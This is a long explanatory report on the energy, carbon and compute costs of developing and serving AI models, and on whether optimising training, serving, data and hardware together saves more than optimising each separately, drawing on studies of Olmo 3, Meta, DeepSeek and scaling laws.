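The training phases specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 used 98 MWh. This was 17 times as much as the corresponding phases for the version without long reasoning, but far less than the roughly 1,500 MWh used in the model's earlier training. Generating attempted answers took 87% of the 98 MWh. These answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training steps that used them. Reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours for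 the whole Olmo 3 family, counting experiments but not synthetic data.

Synthetic data makes the boundary between stages even less clear. The Allen Institute used 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips to run models that wrote training examples and filtered out problems that were too easy. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. The GPU-hours are not directly comparable, because each AMD processor drew about a third as much power as an H100.

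All of this computing is for development, but classifying it by type of computation would count synthetic data generation, about a sixth of Olmo 3's operational footprint, as inference. Adding all the reinforcement learning would bring inference to perhaps 30%, before the public had used the model. Industry-wide claims about "inference" can therefore include a good deal of work that developers would record as R&D.

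AI agents now also carry out experiments. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI spends heavily on inference for agents that do research. An agent uses energy to plan an experiment, write the code and read the results, and running the experiment uses additional energy. OpenAI estimates that monitoring the models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. If agents make experiments easier to run, researchers may run more of them.

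### The carbon cost of making the hardware

Manufacturing emissions occur before a machine does any work, so analysts divide them among the jobs it performs over its life:

embodied carbon of a job = emissions from making the machine × (time the job uses the machine ÷ the machine's total time in use)

For the OLMo models, Morrison and colleagues assumed that manufacturing one GPU and its share of the server emits 463 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent. Spread over four years of continuous use, or about 35,000 hours, this is 0.013 kilograms per hour. If the GPU worked only half the time, the emissions per working hour would double.

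Wu and colleagues assumed that servers last three to five years and are in use 30–60% of the time. A server that lasts five years at 60% utilisation provides more than three times as many working hours as one that lasts three years at 30%, so its manufacturing emissions per working hour are less than a third as high.

Roughly 30% of the emissions from Meta's large AI tasks were embodied and 70% were operational, with operational emissions calculated from the local electricity mix. Cleaner electricity reduces operational emissions but not the embodied emissions of existing machines. If a task causes 30 tonnes of embodied and 70 tonnes of operational emissions, switching to electricity with 90% lower emissions cuts the operational part to 7 tonnes. The total falls from 100 tonnes to 37, and the embodied share rises from 30% to 81%.

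Google's figures for Gemini show the same effect. Embodied emissions are 30% of a median prompt's total when Google counts its purchases of clean electricity, but only 11% when it does not. A high embodied share may therefore mean that a company uses clean electricity, or that it counts its purchases in a favourable way, rather than that its hardware was especially polluting to make.

The embodied share for Olmo 3 was only 4%, partly because Morrison and colleagues assumed that chips work continuously. Another reason is that an H100 draws a lot of power at full load. Generating an hour's electricity for it on the Texas grid, including server and building overhead, emits about 0.4 kilograms, roughly 30 times the embodied figure.

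All these estimates rest on weak data about manufacturing. Wu and colleagues had no figures for Meta's GPU servers, so they used figures for an Apple computer with a 28-core processor and two graphics cards, and assumed half that amount for servers without GPUs. Morrison and colleagues took their figure from an earlier study of the BLOOM language model because Nvidia published none for its chips. The range from 4% to 30% reflects both these substitutions and real differences between companies.

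### Why idle chips matter

Across tens of thousands of training runs in Meta's research cluster, most experiments used GPUs at only 30–50% of capacity. Denain and Wu explain that chips used for research often sit idle between runs, after a job fails, or while someone fixes a program. Developers prepare final runs more carefully because stopping thousands of chips at once is expensive.

During the training of OLMo 2 7B, each H100 drew more than 600 watts while working and just over 100 watts while the system paused to save a copy of the model. A chip that alternated between those levels and worked 40% of the time would average 300 watts, so each hour of work would take 750 watt-hours instead of 600, an increase of 25%. Embodied carbon per hour of work would be 2.5 times that of a chip that never stopped, and the developer would need 2.5 times as many chips to finish in the same time.

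Chips can also sit idle in a carefully managed run. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs generated attempts while another adjusted the parameters, and the second group spent about 75% of its time waiting for the first. For the version without long reasoning, the two groups used the same number of GPU-hours and would have cost the same to rent, but the group that generated attempts used 4.7 times as much energy.

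Even a chip that is always busy may use only a fraction of its computing speed, because it spends time moving data or waiting for other chips. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 15–35% of their theoretical peak during the main phase of training. This measure differs from utilisation in Meta's cluster, so comparing the two percentages does not show which runs were more efficient.

Running several experiments on one GPU can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle and reduce how many chips a company has to buy. Wu and colleagues caution that this may increase operational emissions, although it spreads the embodied carbon over more work. Meta also freed up to 25% of its web servers at quiet times for other jobs, including training.

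## Why can optimising one stage raise the cost of the whole cycle?

Making one stage of the cycle cheaper can save less overall than expected for two reasons. The stage may account for so little of the total cost that even a large saving there barely matters (poor coverage), or the change may make another stage more expensive (an interaction). Poor coverage limits the saving but can't turn it into a loss, so only interactions between stages can raise the cost of the whole cycle.

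### How much one stage can save

Suppose each stage i accounts for a share sᵢ of the total cost, and engineers make it kᵢ times cheaper. As a fraction of the original cost,

remaining cost = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + sₙ/kₙ

where k is 1 for any stage they leave alone. Computer scientists know the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

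In 2022, Meta used roughly 10% of its AI machines for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for serving. If costs followed those shares, making training free would save only 20% of the total. Cutting the cost of serving to a tenth would leave 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.37 of the original cost, a saving of 63%. Experimentation and training would then make up 81% of what remained. Cutting the cost of serving tenfold again would save only another 6% of the original cost, while halving the cost of experimentation and training would save 15%.

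In *Tu(r)ning AI Green*, Rajput, Saad and Sharma (2025) measured this effect on a small scale. They trained an existing text model to recognise security flaws in computer code, changing one technique at a time and recording the energy used at each step. A faster inference engine cut the energy for evaluating the finished model by 91%, but total energy fell by only 8% because training used about nine-tenths of the total. The same engine would save a far larger share of the total energy for a model with millions of users.

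These savings are a reason to work on every expensive stage, but separate teams could achieve them all without coordinating. Coordination matters when stages interact, as in a small example from the same experiment. When Rajput and colleagues trimmed the texts before training, the energy used to split them into tokens rose about 700-fold, to 0.0035 kWh, but total energy fell by 0.24 kWh, or 47%, with a slight loss of accuracy. Someone responsible only for preparing the data would have had good reason to reject the change.

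### Why heavy use favours a smaller model

The best-studied interaction is between training and serving. By the standard approximation, the computing that a language model uses over its lifetime is

lifetime computing = 6ND + 2NT

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens it reads or writes while serving users. Both terms contain N, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for every token. Only the first contains D. Longer training costs more once, while a larger model costs more every time someone uses it.

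A developer can trade size against training length without changing the model's quality. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, start from the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in their Chinchilla study:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.336 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.283

Call the second term a, the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third term b, the loss due to limited training data. If the developer makes the model 1% smaller, D has to rise by about (0.336a ÷ 0.283b)% to keep the loss the same. The smaller size cuts the whole lifetime cost by 1%. The extra data raises only the training part, which is 3D ÷ (3D + T) of the total. Shrinking the model pays until these effects balance, which happens when

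0.336a ÷ 0.283b = 1 + T ÷ 3D

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and the condition gives the Chinchilla optimum, which reaches that loss with the least training compute. As T grows, the right-hand side rises above 1. The optimal model then has a larger a and a smaller b, so it has fewer parameters and is trained on more tokens.

The equation has no general algebraic solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically. The table shows their results for a loss of 1.96, with compute in units of 10²³ FLOPs. The 30-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train.

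| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 2.81 | 3.00 | 5.81 |
| 5 trillion | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 3.22 | 1.64 | 4.86 |
| 10 trillion | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 2.81 | 6.00 | 8.81 |
| 10 trillion | 13.6 billion | 4.43 trillion | 3.61 | 2.72 | 6.33 |

Choosing a model's size and training length with serving in mind reduces total compute by 16% if the model will serve 5 trillion tokens and by 28% if it will serve 10 trillion. At 10 trillion, training takes 29% more compute and serving takes 55% less. A training team that chose the 30-billion-parameter model instead would save 0.8 × 10²³ FLOPs in training but add 3.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to serving.

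Minimising only the computing used for serving would be even worse. By the same fit, a model with 5 billion parameters would need roughly 100 trillion training tokens to reach this loss. Even after serving 10 trillion tokens, it would have used more than three times as much computing in total as the 30-billion-parameter model. Optimising training and serving together saves little when a model is lightly used. The saving is only 2.6% for a model that serves 200 billion tokens and has the quality that 7 billion parameters normally give.

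FLOP counts understate the cost of serving a model, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. Under those assumptions, the cheapest way to reach a loss of 1.96 and serve 17.5 billion requests (about 5 trillion tokens) is to train a model with 8.58 billion parameters on 12.1 trillion tokens. This takes 2.2 times as much training compute as the 30-billion-parameter model but cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The 1% figure is at the low end of published values. A service that processes many requests together uses its chips more efficiently, which moves the cheapest choice back towards a larger model.

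All these results depend on a curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted almost entirely to models with fewer than about 100 training tokens per parameter. To test longer training, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling as they added data, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. But when they included the longest runs in the fit, the curves became flatter. Compared with what the usual formula predicts, extra data helps less at extreme ratios, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is probably lower and the saving smaller.

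Developers have nevertheless moved towards training models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this deliberate overtraining as common for models that will serve many requests.

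### When the model reasons or tries again

Reasoning answers are about ten times as long as ordinary ones, so switching to reasoning raises T, which favours an even smaller model under the lifetime formula. But Sardana and colleagues assume that models with equal loss need the same number of tokens, whereas a smaller model may have to reason for longer or make more attempts.

The formula also leaves out some of the compute needed for long answers. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) add a term for the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. They treat reasoning as a search through a network of skills, in which each step may succeed or fail, and derive the compute use and success rate of several strategies, including one long chain of reasoning, a branching search and a vote among several answers.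 The best strategy depends on the difficulty of the task and the capability of the model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues conclude that developers who choose model size, training data and reasoning length in isolation risk missing combinations that need less compute. The theory reproduces several known patterns, but it doesn't show how much a commercial developer would save.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, tested a simpler case, in which a model makes k separate attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

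1 − (1 − p)^k

The analysis uses one fixed compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for serving, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each problem. A model half the size can therefore make twice as many attempts. Suppose a large model solves a problem on 30% of attempts and a small one on only 5%, but the serving budget allows the large model one attempt and the small model 27. The small model then finds at least one correct answer 75% of the time.

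Roberts and colleagues evaluated 106 real models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight tasks. At the largest training budget, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on every task. On simple arithmetic reasoning, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for one with 901 million. Some other scores were so low that the difference hardly matters, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of school science questions. Overtrained models kept their advantage after further training on particular tasks, though the best models were less heavily overtrained, because overtrained models are harder to adapt.

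The measure gives full credit if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one it was. This suits code or proofs that a program can check. In other cases the service needs a way to choose among the answers, which takes computing power and sometimes fails. Extra attempts also don't help on problems that the small model can never solve. None of the models reached a billion parameters, so the evidence for the direction of the shift is stronger than the evidence for its size in frontier models.

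### Other trade-offs between stages

Several well-known techniques for saving energy also move costs from one stage to another.

| Technique | Where costs rise | Where costs fall | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training and running a large teacher model | Training a small model of a given quality | The teacher already exists or has other uses |
| Architecture search | Experimentation | Serving | Many queries use the resulting design |
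| Data selection | Data | Training | The model in training is much larger than the one choosing the data |
| Sparse models | Memory and hardware manufacture | Computing in training and serving | Heavy use keeps the extra hardware busy |
| Early hardware replacement | Hardware manufacture | Electricity for every stage | Machines are busy and the electricity is carbon-intensive |

**Distillation.** A small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) separate the computing into three parts, which by the standard approximation are

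6 × student size × student's tokens + 2 × teacher size × student's tokens + 6 × teacher size × teacher's tokens

Distillation uses compute to train the student, run the teacher over the student's training text, and train the teacher. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it over that text takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student, not counting the teacher's own training.

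Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the teacher's training and made only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation did better if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but only up to a compute budget that grew with the student's size.

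In an architecture search, a developer tests many network designs to find one that runs well on particular chips. Wright and colleagues class this as using resources in development to reduce those needed in deployment. The lifetime formula cannot show this saving because it assumes that all conventional models with N parameters take the same resources to serve. Yet *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that wider models with fewer layers answer faster than narrow, deep ones of the same size. Whether a search saves energy overall depends on the number of queries. A hypothetical search that used 100 MWh and saved 0.02 Wh per query would break even after 5 billion queries, which is two days of ChatGPT's reported traffic in mid-2025 but more than many models ever receive.

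**Data selection.** Training on only the most useful tenth of a dataset saves compute, but finding that tenth also takes compute. Yin and Rush (2024) counted both against one budget in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, training more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Selecting examples by keyword takes almost no compute. A more powerful method estimates how each example would change the model's parameters, which takes about as much compute as training on that example.

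Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model scores a whole dataset in this way, and the developer then trains on the best 5%. If the model in training also has 7 billion parameters, scoring alone uses as much computing as training on the whole dataset, so the total is 5% higher than without selection. If it has 70 billion, scoring and training together use 15% of the computing needed to train on the whole dataset. Yin and Rush found that selection methods that need a lot of computing were almost never the best way to use a fixed amount of it. They estimate that the model in training has to be about 5 times as large as the selecting model for one such method to be the best choice, and 10 times as large for another.

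However, their budget doesn't include anything after training. If better data allowed a smaller model to reach the same quality, serving that model might save more compute than even a compute-heavy selection method uses. Developers can also reuse the scores for several models. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) similarly concludes that compute-heavy selection makes sense only when it is spread over enough later training.

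**Sparse models.** Mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation but not memory. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, no matter how few parameters it uses at a time. Wu and colleagues warned in 2022 that such models can use less operating energy but have a larger embodied footprint because they need more hardware. A busy service shares those chips among many simultaneous requests, but a small one may leave most of their computing capacity unused. Memory has also become more expensive. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites surveys showing that contract prices for memory chips rose by 80–90% in one quarter at the start of 2026.

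**Early hardware replacement.** Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that making new chips can cause more emissions than running them saves, so the best time to replace a machine depends on both. Morrison and colleagues' figures for an H100 in Texas are 463 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent to make it and about 0.4 kilograms an hour to run it. On these figures, a replacement that caused the same manufacturing emissions and halved the electricity use would offset those emissions after roughly three months of continuous use. If the electricity were 90% cleaner, this would take about 2.6 years, or more than five years if the chip ran half the time, which is longer than many servers stay in use.

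### Why a joint optimum cannot cost more

Stage-by-stage work ends with some combination of settings that reaches the required quality. Call it x′, and its total cost C(x′). The joint optimum, x*, is by definition the cheapest of all the combinations that reach that quality. Since x′ is one of them,

C(x*) ≤ C(x′)

The two costs are equal if the stages do not interact, meaning that each stage's cost depends only on its own settings and the quality requirement does not link the stages. They are also equal if optimising each stage separately happens to give the same settings as optimising them jointly, as it does for training and serving when nobody uses the model.

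Teams that take turns adjusting their own settings to reduce the total cost may not reach the joint optimum, as the example of the 30-billion-parameter model shows. A team that could change only the model's size could not shrink it without missing the required quality, and a team that could change only the length of training would raise the total cost by extending it. Shrinking the model and training it for longer would together save 28% at 10 trillion tokens.

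The inequality follows from logic alone, so it doesn't show that joint optimisation saves much in practice. It compares the finished settings and leaves out the cost of finding them. Applying it also requires a correct estimate of every stage's cost, including the cost of serving a model that nobody has used yet.

### When stage-by-stage work is good enough

Developers have to choose a model's size before they know how many people will use it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites Google figures showing that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, 480 trillion in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in 2026. Demand can also be lower than expected. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved as scaling laws predicted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

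Zhao and Ren give a simple test for such decisions. At equal quality, a smaller model becomes the cheaper choice once the number of tokens served exceeds

extra training cost ÷ saving per token served

For the models with 13.6 billion and 30 billion parameters, this break-even point is about 2.5 trillion tokens. If the developer expected 10 trillion tokens but the actual number was only 1 trillion, the smaller model would have cost 14% more in total.

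If the cost per token is fixed, the expected cost depends only on average demand. With an 80% chance of serving 1 trillion tokens and a 20% chance of serving 20 trillion, average demand is 4.8 trillion, and the smaller model has the lower expected cost, by about 13%. But four times out of five, the smaller model costs more. A large company with many models can accept that risk more easily than a start-up with one.

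Planning for serving can save computing even when demand is uncertain, because moderate forecasting errors add little. A developer who planned for 5 trillion tokens and served 10 trillion, or the reverse, would use less than 3% more computing than with a perfect forecast. A tenfold error, between 1 trillion and 10 trillion, would add 16–20%. Ignoring serving altogether would add 39% if the model served 10 trillion tokens, so even a poor forecast is often better than none.

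Separate budgets are harder to overcome. Wu and colleagues explain that Meta built the infrastructure for each stage with a different aim: efficient storage and delivery for data, researchers' productivity for experimentation, throughput for training, and throughput with a limit on slow responses for serving. A training team with a fixed allowance has little reason to use 29% more computing so that another team can use 55% less. Charging the training team for expected serving costs would correct this within one company, but not when one organisation trains an open model and thousands of others run it.

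Coordination also takes staff time, and even a high percentage saving may be too small in dollars to justify it. In Sardana and colleagues' cost estimates, a small model with 175 million requests costs $3,770 over its lifetime. Joint planning halves that, but the $1,880 saved would hardly pay for a day of meetings. At 17.5 billion requests, a similar percentage saving is worth $6.3 million.

The lifetime formula also leaves out experimentation, which takes more computing than final runs at several developers. Suppose experiments take four times as much computing as training the 30-billion-parameter model, roughly the proportion for Olmo 3, and that this amount is the same whichever model the developer chooses. The 28% saving at 10 trillion tokens then shrinks to 12% of the total. No comparable formula exists for how much experimentation is worth doing, although a few more trial runs could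 save far more computing in training or serving than they use.

When one stage accounts for most of the cost, optimising that stage alone can capture most of the available saving. At 10 trillion tokens, serving accounts for 68% of the 30-billion-parameter model's lifetime cost. If the serving team halved the cost per token, for example by storing numbers in fewer bits, the total would fall by 34% with no change to training. Also choosing the model's size and training length to suit the lower serving cost would raise the saving to 45%, so the serving team could achieve about three-quarters of the combined saving on its own.

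## How much has been saved by optimising several things together?

The best-known result is a roughly 810-fold saving on Meta's translation model. The saving is entirely in serving, so it is an example of full-stack optimisation rather than joint optimisation of the whole cycle. Full-stack optimisation improves the model, software and hardware behind one task. Results that span several stages of the cycle are smaller or sacrifice some quality, and none of them compares joint optimisation with equally well-funded work on separate stages.

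### The 810-fold saving on Meta's translation model

Wu and colleagues reported in 2022 how Meta's engineers reduced the energy needed to serve the model. The engineers started with a version that ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) and made four changes in turn. The last column gives energy use relative to the final version, which is set at 1.

| Change | How it saves energy | Saving | Energy use afterwards |
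|---|---|---|---|
| None (CPU baseline) | | | 810 |
| Caching | Stores frequently needed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, instead of recomputing them | 6.7× | 121 |
| GPUs | Run the model on chips that do many calculations in parallel | 10.1× | 12 |
| Half precision | Uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones | 2.4× | 5 |
| Custom operators | Combine many small steps into one program on the GPU | 5× | 1 |

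The four factors multiply to 812, which matches the total of 810 apart from rounding. They have to match because each factor is the energy use before a change divided by the energy use after it, so the intermediate values cancel out. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, Han and Qu (2026) split a 2.58× speedup into factors of 1.90 and 1.36 in the same way. They point out that the product equals the total by construction, so it doesn't show that the two gains are independent. If Meta had switched to 16-bit numbers before buying GPUs, that step might have saved much less than 2.4×, and a later step correspondingly more.

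The total saving depends on the starting point. A service that already ran on GPUs with a cache and 16-bit numbers could have made only the last fivefold saving. A loose comparison can also exaggerate the gain. Han and Qu's switch to faster software and 4-bit numbers appeared to give a 10.62× speedup, but the old and new systems also differed in how they grouped requests and chose each word. With those differences removed, the speedup was 2.58×.

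It is unclear how much the 810-fold saving reduced emissions across the whole cycle. Serving caused 65% of the translation model's operational carbon emissions, but that share could describe the model before or after the four changes. If it was measured before, the changes cut the total by a factor of only about 2.9, because the other 35% remained. If it was measured after, which seems more likely for a model in production, serving had previously caused 99.9% of emissions and the total fell more than 500-fold. Either way, a team responsible only for serving could have made all four changes.

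### Choosing the amount of data and the size of the model together

Wu and colleagues also tested a choice that affects several stages. They trained recommendation models with different amounts of data and numbers of parameters, and measured the error and the energy per training step. Increasing data and parameters together used less energy for the same error than increasing only one of them.

They then compared two settings on this best line. One had twice the original data and twice the parameters, and the other had 8 times the data and 16 times the parameters. The more modest setting used about a quarter of the energy per step, and its error was 0.004 higher. The steeper of the two curves they fitted gives nearly the same answer:

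error = 0.789 × energy^(−0.004)

By this formula, using a quarter of the energy raises the error by 0.56%, or about 0.0044 in absolute terms. Because the exponent is so small, reducing the error by 1% takes about 12 times the energy.

The fourfold saving therefore comes from accepting slightly worse recommendations. It doesn't measure the benefit of choosing data and model size together, which would require comparing a joint choice with a separate one at equal error. Wu and colleagues plotted such points but didn't quantify the difference. A difference of 0.004 may also matter to a company. In the same paper, they describe an accuracy gain of 0.030 from making Baidu's search model a thousand times larger, and say that this small improvement led to significantly better search results. The two measures of quality differ, but developers clearly devote a lot of resources to small gains.

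The energy saved over a full run may also differ from the energy saved per step, because the larger setting has four times as much data as the modest one. If the extra data requires four times as many steps, the modest setting saves a factor of 16 over the run. If each step processes more data instead, the saving stays at a factor of four. Neither figure includes the energy saved by storing less data or serving a smaller model.

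### Savings that start in the data stage

Better use of data can greatly reduce the computing that experiments need. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sachdeva and others, who found that a well-chosen 10% of a dataset was enough to rank recommendation algorithms in much the same order as the full dataset. The tests ran 5.8 times as fast on average. Reducing the computing for all experimentation at Meta by the same factor would free about 8% of the company's AI power capacity, because experimentation uses only a tenth of it. For Olmo 3, it would save about two-thirds of the GPU-hours used before release, because development took 82% of them.

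Language-model developers probably could not save that much. Some methods help larger models more, so a small test can undervalue them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it now looks beyond the quality of individual samples in small experiments and pays more attention to how different kinds of text work together.

The evidence on training is less specific. In 2024, Wu and colleagues cited research showing that models improve faster with additional data if developers select it well, and that the benefit grows with the size of the dataset. Their 2022 paper mentions that developers could also save energy by keeping and training on less old text, since collections of text can lose half their predictive value in less than seven years. Neither paper reports how much energy these methods have saved in practice.

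Meta measured the power saved by a storage system that takes account of training. Hard disks hold a lot of data but read it slowly, so a company may have to run more disks than it needs for capacity just to supply its GPUs fast enough. Flash memory is faster. *Tectonic-Shift* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta added a flash cache to the hard-disk storage that supplies its training jobs. The cache uses information about the jobs to decide what to keep.

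According to Wu and colleagues, this cache handled more than three times as much reading and writing as a standard cache, which discards whatever has gone unused the longest. It reduced power demand in a petabyte-scale training cluster by 29%. Since Tectonic-Shift is a storage system, this figure presumably excludes the GPUs. The data stage used 31% of the energy of one of Meta's recommendation models, so even a 29% reduction across that stage would save only 9% of the total. The saving would be smaller for a language model, whose training text fits on a few disks. Meta (2026) still describes a storage service with disk and flash tiers, built on the same foundation.

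### Thirty ways to train one small model

*Tu(r)ning AI Green*, the experiment on recognising security flaws in code, tested combinations of methods more systematically. Rajput and colleagues trained the small text model ModernBERT on 217,000 samples. They tried 22 single changes and 8 combinations, running each version three times on one GPU with all other training settings fixed. The unmodified version used 0.512 kWh and had an F1 score of 0.994. F1 combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

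Removing 20 of the model's 22 layers saved 84.6% of the energy and lowered the F1 score by only 0.08%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, saved nearly as much energy but lowered the score by 4%. But gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, raised energy use by 30.7%. Limiting the GPU to 100 watts raised energy use by 26.5% because training took 2.6 times as long.

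The best combination saved 94.6% of the energy, a 19-fold reduction, and lowered the F1 score by 4%. Removing 20 layers alone achieved most of this saving, cutting energy use to 0.079 kWh. The best combination cut it by a further factor of 2.9, to 0.027 kWh, and nearly all the loss of accuracy came with that second step.

Savings were unusually easy to achieve on this task, since two layers did it almost as well as 22. Training also accounted for most of the energy use, because the researchers never served the model to users. They switched methods on and off without adjusting the other settings to suit each combination. The experiment therefore shows the effect of combining methods from several stages, but it is not a full test of joint optimisation.

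### A language model designed around its deployment

Some developers now plan for serving when they design a language model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model for agents, which typically read far more text than they write. DeepSeek mainly aimed to shrink the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory when documents run to a million tokens.

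DeepSeek changed the model's architecture and number precision together. Groups of layers share one cache, and the second half of the network builds its main cache from the output of the first half. Most of a prompt can then skip the second half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The main cache also stores each number in 4 bits instead of 8.

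The third change is in deployment. Each layer also keeps a detailed cache of the last 128 tokens, which DeepSeek no longer saves to long-term storage. If the system needs this cache later, it reconstructs an approximation by reprocessing 128 tokens, whereas an exact reconstruction for 20 layers would require reprocessing 2,560 tokens.

The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, about a quarter as much as in the previous model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The cache in long-term storage shrinks to about an eighth, because dropping the detailed part removes almost half of it and the rest shrinks to a quarter. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, at a length of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash already needed only 10% of the computing per token and 7% of the cache of the generation before it.

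This work spans training and serving because DeepSeek prepared the model for these shortcuts during training. Post-training used the 4-bit cache and simulated the approximate reconstruction, so that the model could adapt to the errors they introduce. A serving team given a finished model could apply similar shortcuts, but would probably lose more quality.

DeepSeek also used training to give users control over the length of answers, penalising long reasoning more heavily when the prompt asked for less effort. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.2%, but used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 kept most of the accuracy of the maximum setting while using less than half as many tokens.

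DeepSeek gives no figures for electricity, GPU-hours or the cost of experiments, so it is unknown how much energy all this saves. The saving from shrinking the cache to a quarter of its size depends on whether the freed memory lets each chip handle more requests, so energy use may not fall by the same proportion. The new model is also larger, with 552 billion main parameters against 284 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Training took about 1.7 times as much computing by the standard approximation, which leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another.

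The effect on serving depends on what people use the model for. Counting only active parameters, the new model needs 38% less computing than its predecessor to read a token and 23% more to write one. It also needs less computing to handle earlier tokens, and on long texts this saving can outweigh the extra computing for writing.

The new model also performed better, scoring 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line, compared with 82.7% for its predecessor. More and better data probably contributed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of designing the parts together.

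### Do savings multiply?

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the gains from improving data, models, systems, data centres and electricity supply multiply together. This is true of some of them, because they save the same proportion whatever else has changed. A lower PUE reduces the building's overhead on every unit of energy the computers use, and cleaner electricity reduces the emissions from every unit the building uses.

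Savings in different stages add rather than multiply. If training and serving each use half the energy and each becomes ten times as efficient, total energy use falls tenfold, not a hundredfold.

Two methods used within one stage may remove the same waste. Suppose half of a service's queries are repeats, and either of two caches can answer all of them without running the model. Each cache alone halves the work. Installing both also only halves it, because no repeats reach the second cache. Multiplying the two savings would wrongly predict a fourfold reduction.

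More often, the overlap is partial. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, measured combinations of methods on seven models that control robots. They apply Amdahl's law to the steps within serving:

share of total time saved = share of time spent in the affected step × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup of that step)

A method that doubles the speed of a step taking 60% of the total time saves 30% of that time. If an earlier improvement has already cut the step to a third of its original time, the step takes only 33% of the remaining total, and the same method saves 17% of it. Speeding up the other steps instead makes the method save a larger share. If those steps shrink from 40% of the original total to 10%, the unchanged step takes 86% of what remains, and doubling its speed saves 43%.

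Methods can also conflict. Waseem and Hassan tested a technique that speeds up a robot model by discarding half the image tokens. It cut running time by 21.4% compared with a slow version of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, but by only 6.9% compared with FlashAttention, a faster version. The technique chooses which tokens to discard using intermediate results that FlashAttention never writes to memory, so the model has to use the slower version.

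Waseem and Hassan advise developers to remeasure a saving if an earlier change altered the GPU's work, as compilation, pruning and quantisation do. A saving is more likely to carry over if the earlier change only removed delays in starting that work. Savings also depend on the hardware. Storing one model's parameters in 8 bits made it faster on one type of GPU and slower on another.

*Judge Decoding* (2025) reports a similar problem with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check. Most published speedups shrink on well-optimised software. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced about 45 tokens a second on such software without speculative decoding, but about 33 on slower, more common software with a leading version of the technique.

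The savings from two methods are more likely to overlap when both methods reduce the same thing. *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (2026) groups quantisation with cache compression because both reduce memory use and data movement. Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps in writing an answer, and continuous batching keeps chips busier.

Rajput and colleagues measured most methods both alone and in combination. The table compares the measured savings from combining methods with the savings predicted by multiplying together the fraction of energy use that remains after each method alone.

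| Methods combined | Predicted saving | Measured saving | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation, 16-bit numbers | 51.0% | 46.0% | +0.03% |
| Removing 12 layers, compilation, 16-bit numbers | 74.9% | 73.7% | −0.07% |
| Removing 12 layers, shorter texts, compilation | 83.2% | 80.8% | −0.26% |
| Faster attention, faster data loading, tuned optimiser | 44.4% | 30.5% | −3.29% |
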